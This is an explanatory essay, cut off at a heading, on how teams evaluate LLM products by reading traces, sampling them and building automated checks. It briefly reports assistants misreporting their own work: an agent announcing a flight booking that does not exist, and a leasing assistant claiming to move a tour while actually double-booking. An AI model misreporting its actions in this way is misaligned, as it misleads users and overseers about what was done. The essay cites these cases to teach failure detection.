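# Expert review of LLM application traces and automated metrics: how product teams evaluate what they build

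## What a trace is and how an LLM product can be judged

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. Many companies now build products on LLMs, such as assistants that answer customers, search contracts or book appointments, usually by sending requests to a model that another firm runs. Developers cannot test these products quite as they test ordinary software, because the same request may get different answers at different times and many answers are only partly right. Product evaluation measures whether a particular application does what its users need, and practitioners call the individual tests "evals". Teams do this partly by reading records of what the application did and partly by scoring it automatically. Practitioners disagree about how far the scoring can replace the reading.

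### One tour request

Nurture Boss sells a virtual leasing assistant to apartment landlords. According to the company's *Leasing Shouldn’t Feel Like It’s 1974*, the assistant answers prospective tenants by email, text, voice and chat, and schedules tours in the landlord's customer database. The exchange below is invented, but an assistant of this kind could easily produce it.

On Tuesday 2 June a woman texts to ask whether she can see a two-bedroom flat two weeks from now, after work, and whether a large dog is all right. The software logs everything. The log starts with the system prompt, the developers' instructions to the model, which she never sees: offer tours only in office hours, repeat the date back before booking, and bring in a human on request. Her message comes next, followed by the data that the application retrieved for the model, a list of vacant flats and the building's pet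 policy, which bars dogs over 25 kilograms. The model then makes two tool calls, which are requests to other software. The first looks up free slots in the calendar on Tuesday 9 June and gets back 5.30 p.m. The second books that slot, which adds a row with her name to the calendar, and gets back a success message. The assistant replies that she has a tour on Tuesday 9 June at 5.30 and that the team looks forward to meeting her.

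A trace is the full record of one interaction with an LLM product, including user messages, model replies, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results. The consultant Hamel Husain explains in *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (2024) that the term comes from software engineering, where it means the logged sequence of events in a user session or a request. Vendors of logging tools define the limits of a trace differently. Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evals together, advise in hamel.dev's *AI Evals* that the record should continue past any handover to a human employee, until the customer has what she needs or the session ends, because many failures happen at the handover.

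Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the surrounding systems when the run ends, such as the row in the calendar. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked" while the database holds no reservation. Even a real reservation may be worthless. Respage's *15,000 Upvotes & 700+ Comments Prove Your AI Leasing Bot Can Ruin* (2025) includes a complaint from a renter who drove an hour to a tour with a confirmed booking and found the leasing office closed.

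### Why a benchmark score reveals little here

Model developers publish benchmark scores with each release. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks for comparing general-purpose models, such as GPQA Diamond for graduate-level science questions or Terminal-Bench for work at a computer's command line. Even if the model inside the leasing assistant scores very well on both, the assistant still booked the wrong week, and those scores don't cover several of the possible causes. The application may never have given the model today's date, or it may have supplied the pet policy as the ninth document of ten. Husain and Shankar give the example of an agent that cancels orders, which should be judged on whether it picked the right order and waited for the cancellation to succeed before announcing it. Benchmarks can't check this because, as the hamel.dev guide points out, they have no access to the shop's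 systems.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, draws on interviews with 19 practitioners. Most of them build on other firms' models and have to judge the whole system, including its interface, retrieval and prompts. Some had collected plenty of evaluation data but still could not tell whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model was at fault.

Benchmarks still help a team pick a model to start from, and a stronger model might well get the date right more often. They also match a general product more closely than a narrow one like a leasing assistant, which is why the hamel.dev guide recommends starting with public benchmarks for a coding agent that handles a wide variety of tasks.

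### Four ways to judge the trace

A letting agent would need perhaps a minute to spot two problems in this trace without being told what to look for. The week is wrong, and the tour is probably pointless because the assistant had already retrieved a policy that may bar the dog but didn't mention it. If the review screen shows only the conversation, though, she could miss a failed booking, because the conversation looks the same whether or not the appointment is in the calendar. Husain and Shankar therefore want reviewers to see the confirmation or database entry beside the trace, and to ask "Has an appointment been made?" where an engineer might ask whether the tool call succeeded (hamel.dev). Anthropic considers human grading the gold standard for quality, but also expensive and slow, with noise from fatigue and differences between reviewers.

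A code check is ordinary code that tests a fixed rule. Here it could check that the calendar has exactly one booking under this phone number, within office hours, and the trace would pass. Rechat, which makes software for estate agents, had hundreds of such checks on its assistant when Husain described them in 2024. One has the assistant create a contact and then look it up, and it fails unless the database returns exactly one record. Another searches replies for internal identifiers that users should never see. These checks cost almost nothing to repeat, so a team can run them on every code change.

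Checking that the date is *right* requires knowing which date the customer meant. In a test, the developer wrote the customer's message and can record the correct date, "16 June", next to it. In live traffic, nobody has recorded the correct date, so the code has nothing to compare the 9th with.

Writing down "16 June" is a simple case of comparison with a reference answer, an example of a correct response that someone prepares in advance. This works well for a single field but can go badly wrong for a whole reply. The correct message and the one the woman received differ in a single number, so a score for similarity of wording would rate them nearly identical and give a lower score to a correct reply in other words. A good solution that nobody foresaw can also fail the comparison. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5, one of its earlier models, found a loophole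 in the policy that served the user better than the expected solution, and failed the test as written. HOAi's *How we evaluate AI agents* describes property management agents whose work could not be checked by matching a simple string, because a correct answer meant making the right tool calls in order and sending the request to the right place, as a human reviewer would judge it. HOAi replays more than 1,000 past scenarios and uses a language model to grade the results.

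A language model in that role is a model judge, and its verdict depends heavily on what its developers ask. If they ask whether the reply to the woman was friendly and helpful, the judge will probably pass it. If they ask whether the booked date matches the date she requested, and supply the date of her message, a capable model will probably fail it. Judges can handle qualities that no fixed rule captures. According to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, they assess relevance, coherence, tone and fit with the user's intent faster and more cheaply than human annotators. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn extend the idea with AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an application's system prompt and then grades traces against them. It would have a fair chance of catching that the assistant never repeated the date back before booking, which the calendar doesn't show.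 But it would have no rule for catching the unanswered question about the dog, because the developers wrote no instruction about pets. A judge asked "did the assistant answer everything the customer asked?" would catch it, but somebody has to think of that question. A judge's verdict can also change from one run to the next, so Anthropic advises teams to calibrate it against human experts.

Teams can also run experiments on live users, giving one group the old version and another the new. These experiments can show whether more people turn up for tours, but not whether the product responded well in this woman's trace.

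### Finding failures and counting them

Evaluation involves two separate tasks, discovery and measurement. Discovery means finding types of failure the team hasn't named yet, and measurement means counting how often a named type occurs.

A real Nurture Boss trace, reproduced by How I AI, shows why discovering failures is hard to automate in advance. A customer's message included the words "What's up to four month rent?" The assistant treated this as a question about rent specials when it should have asked what the customer meant. A developer would probably not think to write a test for that sentence. Once someone reading the trace has named the failure, for example "guesses at a garbled question", the team can build a judge to check ten thousand other traces for it.

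The company discovered its trouble with dates the same way. In hamel.dev's *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, Husain recounts how the founder's team built a simple viewer with a box for notes beside each conversation. After annotating dozens of conversations, they found that the assistant failed 66% of the time on requests such as a tour "two weeks from now". The evidence for this discovery is good enough to act on, but the 66% is a rough measurement, because only some of those dozens of conversations can have mentioned dates. The account also comes from a consultant describing a success with his own method.

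Teams get into trouble when they confuse finding new failures with measuring known ones. If the leasing assistant passes every code check, the team has learned only that the failures it already knew about are absent from those traces. The assistant may still mishandle questions about dogs if no check covers them. Similarly, Husain and Shankar point out in the hamel.dev guide that software that automatically rewrites prompts to raise a score can reduce known failures but cannot find new ones. Reading thirty conversations chosen because their users complained may reveal many failures, but it cannot show how common they are. Conversations generated by a model cannot show this either.

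A count of failures is also meaningful only if the definition of the failure stays fixed, whereas discovery needs a reader who is free to change her mind about what good means. Such changes happen more often than one might expect. In an example from the hamel.dev guide, a support agent passes refunds to a human, as company policy requires, and a reviewer realises only after several conversations how frustrating this is for customers. The guide calls this change in standards criteria drift.

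### Older methods under a new name

Error analysis means reading traces, noting what went wrong, and grouping and counting the problems. The practice is older than LLM products. Engineers who train a classifier, such as a spam filter, have long sorted the messages it got wrong by cause and started work on the largest group. Their labelled data already shows which answers are wrong. With free text, somebody must first decide what counts as an error, and Husain and Shankar borrowed a method for this from social research. Researchers who study interviews often write free notes on the transcripts before they settle on any categories (open coding), then group the notes (axial coding). Vendors have since adopted these terms, and Langfuse's *Error Analysis for LLM Applications* teaches open coding using a phone company's support chatbot as an example.

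"Evals" spread as a skill for product teams from 2024. Two days after Husain published his guide that March, the developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that he had known for a while that he needed to get beyond "vibe checks", or informal judgements by feel, but had found no thorough guide to doing it. By September 2025, Lenny's Podcast had devoted an episode to the subject, *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*. Husain writes on his blog that the course he teaches with Shankar has had over 5,000 students from more than 500 companies. Much of what product managers now know about evals therefore comes from two people who sell a course on their method. Their interest in selling it is a reason to examine their evidence carefully, but doesn't show that they are wrong.

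### Who should read first

Husain and Shankar hold that a person who knows the field must read raw traces before any automation begins. The hamel.dev guide says, "Never skip this or delegate it," and gives two main reasons. The reader's standards are partly unspoken, and she works them out by looking at examples. A model that suggests problems too early can also bias her judgement. On Lenny's Podcast (2025), Husain said the most common misconception about evals is that AI can simply do them itself. Once a person has annotated about 30 traces, Husain and Shankar would let a coding agent search the rest for similar cases and have her accept or reject each suggestion. *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) criticises tools that push teams into full automation before anyone has looked at the traces.

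Others would introduce automated evals earlier. Andrew Ng, the machine-learning educator, argues in *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too* (2025) that many teams judge outputs by hand for too long. He would start with perhaps five examples and an unpolished metric, then gradually shift the work from people to automated evals. Anthropic recommends writing evals before the agent can pass them, so that a team has to define success, whereas Husain and Shankar would generally write them only for errors they have already found. Anthropic's engineers still insist on reading traces. When Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, a researcher found ambiguous tasks and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After fixes and with a less restrictive setup for the agent, the score was 95%.

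The boldest version is that capable models can now do most of the discovery too. A model can go through every trace, while an expert may manage a hundred, and most teams lack expert time. Monitoring companies already sell something close to this. Datadog's automated analysis, for example, groups failures and proposes code changes, and engineers decide which groups matter.

Some of the better evidence for this view comes from its best-known critic. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) tried Anthropic's automatic eval builder on traces from an apartment leasing assistant. He disliked most of the process. He had to pick a failure to test before he had read anything, and the tool then combined four different failures into one evaluator. Yet it had found problems with handovers, formatting and voice calls that other automatic approaches had missed, and he called it the strongest performance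 he had seen from a one-shot tool. The trial was livestreamed and did not count what the tool overlooked, so we cannot tell from it how much a human reader would have added.

How a trace can be judged depends largely on whether the standard was written down before anyone started reading. If a landlord has a document saying that staff must mention the pet policy before offering a tour, a model can check every trace against it right away. But a leasing agent might not realise the rule is needed until she reads her fortieth trace, and nobody could have given it to the model before then.

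## Choosing which traces to read, and how many

The leasing agent will find her missing rule only if one of the traces she reads is about a large dog. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month and she has time to read 100. The choice of those 100 determines which failures she can notice and whether the team can use her counts to draw conclusions about the other 9,900.

### Five ways to pick a trace

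Random sampling gives every trace the same chance of selection. It needs no theory about where the failures are, so any kind can turn up, and the share of bad traces in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in real traffic. But it is wasteful. Las-Casas, Mace and colleagues make the same complaint about tracing requests through distributed computer systems, where uniform sampling fills much of the sample with normal runs and misses infrequent ones that sometimes matter.

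Clustering spreads the reading across more kinds of traces. Software groups traces with similar content and the reader takes a few from each group, so she sees voicemails and questions about parking even if they are rare. The groups depend on the features somebody chose, such as the customer's wording or the sequence of tool calls, and a failure that doesn't change those features stays hidden. The woman who asked for a tour in two weeks and got one a week early would probably be in a big group of tour bookings, most of them correct.

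Teams can also sort traces by latency, length, tool calls or retries and read those with the highest values first. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cites a comparison by Majgaonkar and colleagues in which longer and more variable runs were often associated with failure. But a slow reply may only be due to a slow calendar server, and a trace in which the assistant quickly books the wrong week won't rank near the top.

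A team that already has code checks or a model judge can read the traces these flag. The hamel.dev guide suggests using even generic metrics this way, as hints about where to look. But flagged traces over-represent the problems that the checks or judge were built to find.

Traces with negative feedback are worth reading because they show failures that bothered a user enough to report them, but many users say nothing. The woman with the wrong date, for example, can't complain until she notices the error. Pinterest has some evidence on this from content moderation. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found that the share of views going to forbidden content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

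*Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) tested how much targeted selection helps, using a benchmark where agents serve airline and retail customers played by a language model. The study drew 100 traces at random, 100 with at least ten user messages, and 100 using simple rules that look for signs such as a customer rephrasing a request or an agent repeating a tool call. Three annotators, who did not know how each trace had been chosen, judged whether it gave a developer enough evidence to form an idea for an improvement. They judged that 54% of the random traces did, compared with 74% of the long conversations and 82% of the traces chosen by the rules. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. Among runs that had completed their task, the figures were 67% for the rules and 41% for random selection, so the rules were not just finding obvious failures.

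The benchmark's agents failed in 37% of the random traces, so almost any selection would have taught a developer something. A random sample from a product that fails in 2% of conversations would contain far fewer failures. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared four sampling policies on traces from a software engineering agent, with models doing all the reading. No policy was consistently best, and random sampling needed the fewest batches before new categories stopped appearing.

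Chen and colleagues concede that their rules cannot pick out a trace that reads fluently but is factually wrong, such as the wrong-week booking. Husain and Shankar advise keeping some random traces in every batch to catch failures that the team's current signals don't describe. They don't specify a proportion, but if twenty traces in each batch of a hundred were random, a team would have a hundred random traces after five batches. They advise new teams to explore broadly and rely more on signals as they learn. An agent can also choose each next trace based on the reader's labels so far.

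### The odds of seeing a failure at all

If a failure occurs in a share p of all traces, the probability that n random traces do not contain it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs in 3% of traces, 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05, so reading 100 random traces gives about a 95% chance of seeing it.

| Share of traces with the failure | 30 traces | 100 traces | 300 traces |
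|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 3% | 60% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

A sample of n traces has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a failure that occurs at rate p when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For a failure that occurs in 1% of traces, that is 299 traces. When p is small, n is roughly 3/p, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

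By the same approximation, if a reader finds no case of a particular failure in n random traces, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three"). After 100 traces without the failure, it could still affect 3% of conversations, or 300 customers a month in the example.

These figures assume that the reader recognises the failure every time she sees it. If she notices it only half the time, a 1% failure is as hard to find as a 0.5% one, and her chance of finding it in 100 traces drops from 63% to 39%. She may also dismiss a single case as a fluke. If she needs to see a failure at least twice, her chance of doing so in 100 traces is 81% for a 3% failure.

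A failure can be rare overall but very common in one kind of request. Nurture Boss's assistant failed on about two-thirds of requests with dates like "two weeks from now". If 3% of conversations contained such a date, the failure would affect only about 2% of conversations, and a random sample of 100 would include about three with such a date. A team that suspects a problem with dates should search the log for conversations that contain them and read fifty of those.

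### Why targeted samples exaggerate

Fifty conversations about dates will produce an alarming failure rate that is a poor guide to the product as a whole. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, all three samples came from the same pool, but failed runs made up 37% of the random sample, 52% of the sample chosen by rules and 70% of the sample of long conversations. A team that read only long conversations would have estimated the failure rate at nearly double its real level.

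Weighting can correct this if the team knows how likely each trace was to enter the sample. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of the month's 10,000 conversations, and 30% of the flagged conversations are failures, against 2% of the rest. The month then contains 300 + 180 = 480 failures, a true rate of 4.8%. If the team reads 100 flagged and 100 unflagged traces and finds 30 failures in the first group and 2 in the second, dividing 32 by 200 gives 16%, more than three times too high.

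But each flagged trace had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so it stands for 10 conversations, and each unflagged trace had a 1 in 90 chance, so it stands for 90. The weighted count is 30 × 10 + 2 × 90 = 480, which is correct. In general, the estimated failure rate is (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, where N is the number of traces in the month, yᵢ is 1 if sampled trace i failed and 0 if it didn't, and πᵢ is its probability of selection. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator from survey statistics.

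The team has 32 failures to study, where 200 random traces would have supplied about ten. The typical chance error in its estimate is also slightly smaller, about 1.3 percentage points instead of 1.5. But the estimate depends heavily on the two unflagged failures. If the reader had found one or three, it would have been 3.9% or 5.7%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in a related method, where the estimate becomes unstable when a few failures carry most of the weight.

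Weighting can't account for failures that had no chance of being selected. If the team had read only flagged traces, it would have missed the other 180 failures. Pinterest's daily measurement avoids this problem by adding a small constant to every item's risk score before sampling. Risky and widely seen items are more likely to be sampled, but as Dobi and colleagues explain, every item has some chance, and the weights then correct for the unequal chances.

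Complaints are harder to correct for because nobody knows the probability that an unhappy renter will complain. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated this kind of problem using conversations in which users had rated every response. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of others, then calculated average satisfaction as if the sample were random. Collecting more labels narrowed the 95% confidence intervals but left the estimate biased, so the intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

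### When to stop reading

Qualitative researchers stop when new material no longer changes their categories, which they call saturation. The hamel.dev guide applies this to traces. It recommends starting with a pool of about 100 diverse traces, reading at least the first 30 without suggestions from an agent, then continuing for as long as the reader is still learning. The guide is not quite consistent about the 100. One answer has the reader review at least that many, while another has an agent pick out the most informative ones so the reader doesn't have to read them all in order.

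Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls an earlier version of the 100-trace advice "an unmeasured protocol choice" and points out that no controlled result shows the procedure improves an agent. The criticism is fair, although the detection formula gives the number some support after the fact, since a random hundred will probably include any failure that affects 3% of traffic or more. The percentages in the table assume random sampling, so they apply only loosely to a hundred traces chosen for diversity. Jarmak still recommends the procedure because it gives teams a way to build categories that others can check, but wants a separate sampling design for estimating how often rare failures happen. Jarmak would also include runs that look successful, especially where the agent skipped a check or succeeded after an unexplained retry, because a sample of known failures can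 only confirm what the existing tests detect.

When a team reaches saturation also depends on how strictly it defines the term. Lu and colleagues had their system read batches of 30 traces and stop once new categories made up less than a fifth of the changes to its list in two consecutive rounds. They chose a fifth because it was the lowest threshold that let the system finish within a reasonable computing budget. When they tightened it to a tenth, one model needed an average of seven more batches, or 210 more traces. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of code-repair agents, stopped only after two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced nothing new.

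Even that stricter rule can miss serious failures. If the last hundred traces were random, the rule of three suggests that all the unnamed failures together affect less than about 3% of traffic. This estimate is slightly optimistic because the reader kept going until a stretch of traces showed no new kinds of failure. Suppose the leasing assistant turns away one renter in a thousand because her guide dog weighs more than 25 kilograms. A hundred random traces would miss this 90% of the time, and the reader would stop with a possible breach of disability law still in the product. Saturation doesn't measure how much harm a failure does, so a team worried about guide dogs has to search the logs for them or write the test message itself.

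### Inventing queries

Teams also write their own messages when they have too few users to supply traces. Asking a model for "test queries" tends to produce bland, repetitive ones, so the hamel.dev guide starts from dimensions, meaning the ways requests differ. The team picks dimensions where it expects failures. For the leasing assistant, these might be the subject (tour, pets, rent or repairs), the date format (exact, weekday, relative or none) and the channel (text, email or voice), which makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations.

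In the guide, the team first writes 20 combinations by hand to get to know the problem, then uses a model to produce more. The team can generate every combination and filter out the implausible ones, which covers rare cases, or ask the model for plausible combinations directly, which gives more realistic mixtures but misses rare cases. A separate prompt turns each combination into a message, which keeps the phrasing varied. "Tour, relative date, text" might become "can i see the 2 bed two weeks from today, after work?" The team runs each message through the whole application and reads the resulting trace like any other. Generating messages isn't worthwhile for a gap the team can fix at once, such as a prompt that never mentions pets.

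Invented queries cover only the variation somebody thought of. A team that left dates out of its queries would have missed Nurture Boss's trouble with them. The failure rate on invented queries also reflects the mix the team chose, not how often customers ask each thing. The guide warns against relying on invented queries for legal filings, medical records and other specialised documents, for languages and user groups that models represent poorly, and wherever nobody can check whether the examples are realistic. These warnings come from consulting experience, not from measurements of how much results on invented queries differ from results on real ones.

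### When the traces are private

Clinics, law firms and banks may have thousands of traces that the product team isn't allowed to read. The hamel.dev guide recommends first trying to get some real traces the team can read, by asking a customer to share a subset or recruiting test users who agree to a review. Because these people chose to take part, their failure rate may not match that of other users, but their conversations can still reveal failures nobody had anticipated.

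If that isn't possible, the team can work with experts who already have access and make checking part of their normal work. An AI medical research assistant might show a clinician the evidence behind each claim and flag sources that conflict. When she corrects a claim, the team can use the correction as evaluation data, under the same limits on storage and sharing as the original. The team learns far more this way than by asking her whether the answer was helpful.

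The next option is to remove or alter the sensitive details. Redaction software misses things, so someone has to check its output, and if the company may not store the information at all, the redaction must happen before logging. Redaction can also remove evidence of the error. Replacing every date in the leasing trace with "[DATE]" would protect the woman's privacy but hide the wrong booking, while shifting all the dates by the same number of weeks would keep it visible. Synthetic queries are the guide's last resort.

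## Reading traces, writing notes and grouping failures

The leasing agent now has a hundred traces, real or invented, and must turn them into a list of things to fix. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe how error analysis turns her free-form notes into a count of failure modes, the recurring, named ways in which the product fails. Shankar and Husain's textbook *Evals for AI Engineers* (2026) has a chapter on the method. She can do it in a spreadsheet, but several of the method's rules affect what the final counts mean.

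### Writing the notes

The reader needs the whole trace because a reply can look fine by itself. In *How to Master AI Evals*, a recorded walkthrough, Husain reads a Nurture Boss conversation with a renter in California who is moving to Texas. The assistant offers a virtual tour, the renter asks for 9 a.m. tomorrow, and the assistant confirms the virtual tour. But the building doesn't do virtual tours, so the software has booked an in-person visit. The assistant also gives the date as the 22nd, the day of the conversation. When the renter points this out, the assistant says it has moved the tour, but the log contains a second call to the booking tool, so the landlord now has two appointments that nobody will keep.

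On Lenny's Podcast, Husain said his rule for a trace like this is to write down the first error and move on to the next trace. Early errors often cause later ones, so fixing the first may remove the rest. The rule also keeps the work quick. Husain estimates that a reader who knows the system prompt can scan a trace in about 30 seconds.

The rule distorts the counts, though. In the invented tour request, the wrong week comes first. A reader who stops there never records the failure involving the dog, which correcting the dates won't fix. Suppose that out of 100 traces, 10 have a date failure, 10 have a pet failure, and 4 have both, with the date failure first. The team will count 10 date failures but only 6 pet failures. Husain and Shankar let the reader tag every independent failure if she has time, and Husain wrote two notes on the California trace, about the virtual tour and the rescheduling.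 Neither covers the wrong date. If a team plans to compare its counts, the extra tagging seems worth the time.

People reviewing traces leave the causes of failures for later. According to the hamel.dev guide, they write better notes and get through more traces when they aren't also diagnosing. This rule is hard to follow, and one of Husain's own notes on the podcast, "conversation flow is janky because of text message", already suggests a cause.

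Andrew Ng looks for the faulty component while reading traces. His *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2* describes an agent that writes search queries, runs them, picks sources and drafts a report. The reader checks the output of every step and finds the one that most often performs significantly worse than a person would. This suits a developer whose product has a fixed sequence of steps. A leasing agent can see that a tour was booked for the wrong week, but she can't be expected to know whether the prompt or the calendar software caused the error.

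A team can use both approaches, starting with her notes and adding an engineer's diagnosis once it knows which failures matter. For conversations, Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, suggest a simple first test. If a shopping bot gives the wrong return policy on the fourth turn, the team can ask it the same question in a fresh session. If it still gets the policy wrong, the length of the conversation wasn't the problem.

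Faults that have nothing to do with the model belong in the notes too. In an example from the hamel.dev guide, a support agent tells a customer her order has shipped but provides no tracking link. The reader should record this even if the agent has no way of fetching one. At Nurture Boss, people who texted often split a sentence over four or five messages, and the assistant couldn't handle the fragments. Husain considered this more of a technical problem than a failure of the AI, but he wrote it down, and it became part of the largest category.

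Husain and Shankar advise writing notes detailed enough for a new employee to understand. When the assistant transferred a resident's call without warning, Husain called it "pretty jank" aloud but wrote "Did not confirm call transfer with user", because nobody could later sort a note containing only the word "jank". In their written guide, reviewers also mark each trace pass or fail and explain the passes, but in the walkthrough Husain skips traces with nothing wrong. Explaining passes takes longer, but it captures borderline cases, such as a reply that answers the question and then runs on about the neighbourhood.

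### From notes to a ranked list

The notes below come from Husain's two recorded walkthroughs of Nurture Boss traces. The right-hand column gives the category from his final list that seems to fit each note best.

| What happened | Husain's note | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant had no one-bedroom flat with a study and let the enquiry drop | "Should have handed off to a human" | Human handoff |
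| A renter's texts came in fragments and the replies made little sense | "conversation flow is janky because of text message" | Conversation flow |
| The assistant transferred a resident's call without saying so | "Did not confirm call transfer with user" | Human handoff |
| The assistant promised to look into a bathroom layout and never did | "told user that it would check on bathrooms, but didn't do it" | Follow-up promises not kept |
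| A text message contained formatting codes that phones show as asterisks and brackets | "rendered markdown in a text message" | Output formatting |
| The assistant offered a kind of tour that the building doesn't provide | "offered virtual tour" | None fits well |

To get these categories, Husain exported his notes and asked Claude to propose five or six. The suggestions included "capability limitations" and "misrepresentation". He found several too broad to act on and rewrote them. Shankar's test is whether somebody else could label traces with the category. She wouldn't know what to do with "temporal issues", but "date formatting error" would be clear. Problems that need different fixes should also go in separate categories. The hamel.dev guide warns against putting "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues". Husain and Shankar recommend fewer than ten main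 categories.

The reader then assigns each note to a category on the revised list. Husain had a model do this with a spreadsheet formula, corrected some of its choices, and adjusted the categories until he was reasonably happy. Shankar adds a "none of the above" option, because many notes under that heading mean a category is missing. The virtual tour would be a good candidate for it. Bakshi (2025), in *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader*, recalls a lesson where ChatGPT left "Did not invoke tool" out of its proposed categories. Such omissions are common, and the course catches them by labelling notes by hand.

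The team can then count the errors in each category with a pivot table. In *How to Master AI Evals*, Husain says he found about 40 errors in about 100 traces, and on the podcast his table shows 17 conversation flow issues. If both figures describe the same spreadsheet, as seems likely, conversation flow made up about two-fifths of the errors. With only 40 errors, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 58%. The team can be sure that conversation flow is a big problem, but not that it is more common than the next category in the table.

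A team doesn't have to prioritize the largest category of failures. Husain says a product manager might put failed handoffs first, even if they are less common, because each one does more damage. He gives no formula for weighing frequency against severity, and it would be hard to write a convincing one. Seventeen clumsy text exchanges might do a landlord less harm than two double bookings, but someone who knows the business has to make that judgment. Some failures need no ranking because the fix is obvious. If the prompt has no instruction to avoid formatting codes in text messages, a developer can add one the same day.

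### What the Nurture Boss results are worth

According to Husain's field guide on hamel.dev, three categories accounted for over 60% of the problems at Nurture Boss: conversation flow, handoffs to humans, and rescheduling, which included the trouble with dates. The percentage of conversations affected could be much lower. If 100 traces contained 40 errors, 60% of the errors would affect at most 24 conversations. The list still gave the team several weeks of work.

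For the date problem, the team sorted the failures by type, built tests for them and measured the results of its changes. The success rate on dates rose from 33% to 95%.

This is a consultant's uncontrolled report on his own client, and it doesn't give the number of requests behind either percentage. The improvement probably wasn't luck, since even a rise from 10 successes in 30 to 19 in 20 would be hard to explain by chance. It is less clear what the 95% covers. If the team measured it on the same tests it had used while making the fixes, real customers may have had a lower success rate. The company may also have changed models in the meantime. A team that simply gave the model a calendar after one complaint about a wrong date might have improved results just as much. The case is decent evidence that reading traces can uncover a serious fault that a team can fix. To show that this procedure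 finds more faults than another, someone would have to try both on the same traces.

### What the method borrows from sociology

Open coding is part of grounded theory, a research method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967, after studying how hospital staff dealt with dying patients. They wanted researchers to build theories from interviews and observations instead of only testing theories they already held. Strauss later developed axial coding with Juliet Corbin. In their version, the researcher takes a category and works out what conditions produce it, how people respond and what the consequences are.

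Product teams keep grounded theory's practice of writing notes before choosing categories, but leave out much of the rest. Their axial coding is mostly sorting, because the people reading traces are told not to look for causes. Grounded theorists also write memos on how their categories relate, and choose each new interview to test and extend the theory they are forming. A product team may look for more cases of a failure it has found, but it wants a ranked list of failures rather than an explanation of a social setting. It therefore counts how often each failure occurs, which is rarely the goal in grounded theory.

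Skipping the causal work is probably less of a problem for a product team than for a sociologist. An engineer who suspects that the assistant doesn't know today's date can add the date to the prompt and run the same request again, but a sociologist can't repeat events on a hospital ward with one thing changed. The team still has to return to the causes at some point, because a count of handoff failures doesn't show whether the model ignored its instructions or never had any.

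### What happened when nine people used EvalGen

Starting without categories makes most sense if the person reading the traces doesn't yet know her own standards. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence for this. It introduced a tool called EvalGen and coined the term "criteria drift" based on observations of people using it.

EvalGen helps a developer build automatic checks for a single prompt. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as code and some as instructions to a model judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen then keeps the check that best matches those marks. A report card shows the share of bad outputs that the checks catch and the share of good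 outputs that they wrongly fail.

Shankar and colleagues first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses its criteria without human help. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both tools wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On 84 medical transcripts, each tool caught a third of the bad outputs, though EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and two of them graded the outputs, so the comparison favors human input.

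Then they used a Twitter post to recruit nine practitioners who had built LLM products or pipelines. Each had up to 40 minutes to write checks for a prompt that asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. The practitioners thought aloud as they worked. Six asked EvalGen for criteria straight away, one wrote a criterion before asking, and two began by grading five to ten outputs.

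Five of the nine participants changed their standards as they wanted to add criteria for new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants started with a rule that every entity must be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the "#" character, which suited only the second. A participant who was unsure what to do about hashtags said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

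Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully set the criteria before people judge outputs. A rubric written in advance is incomplete partly because its author can't foresee every kind of bad output, and partly because its wording leaves cases like Nike undecided until someone has to judge one.

### Can a rubric still come first?

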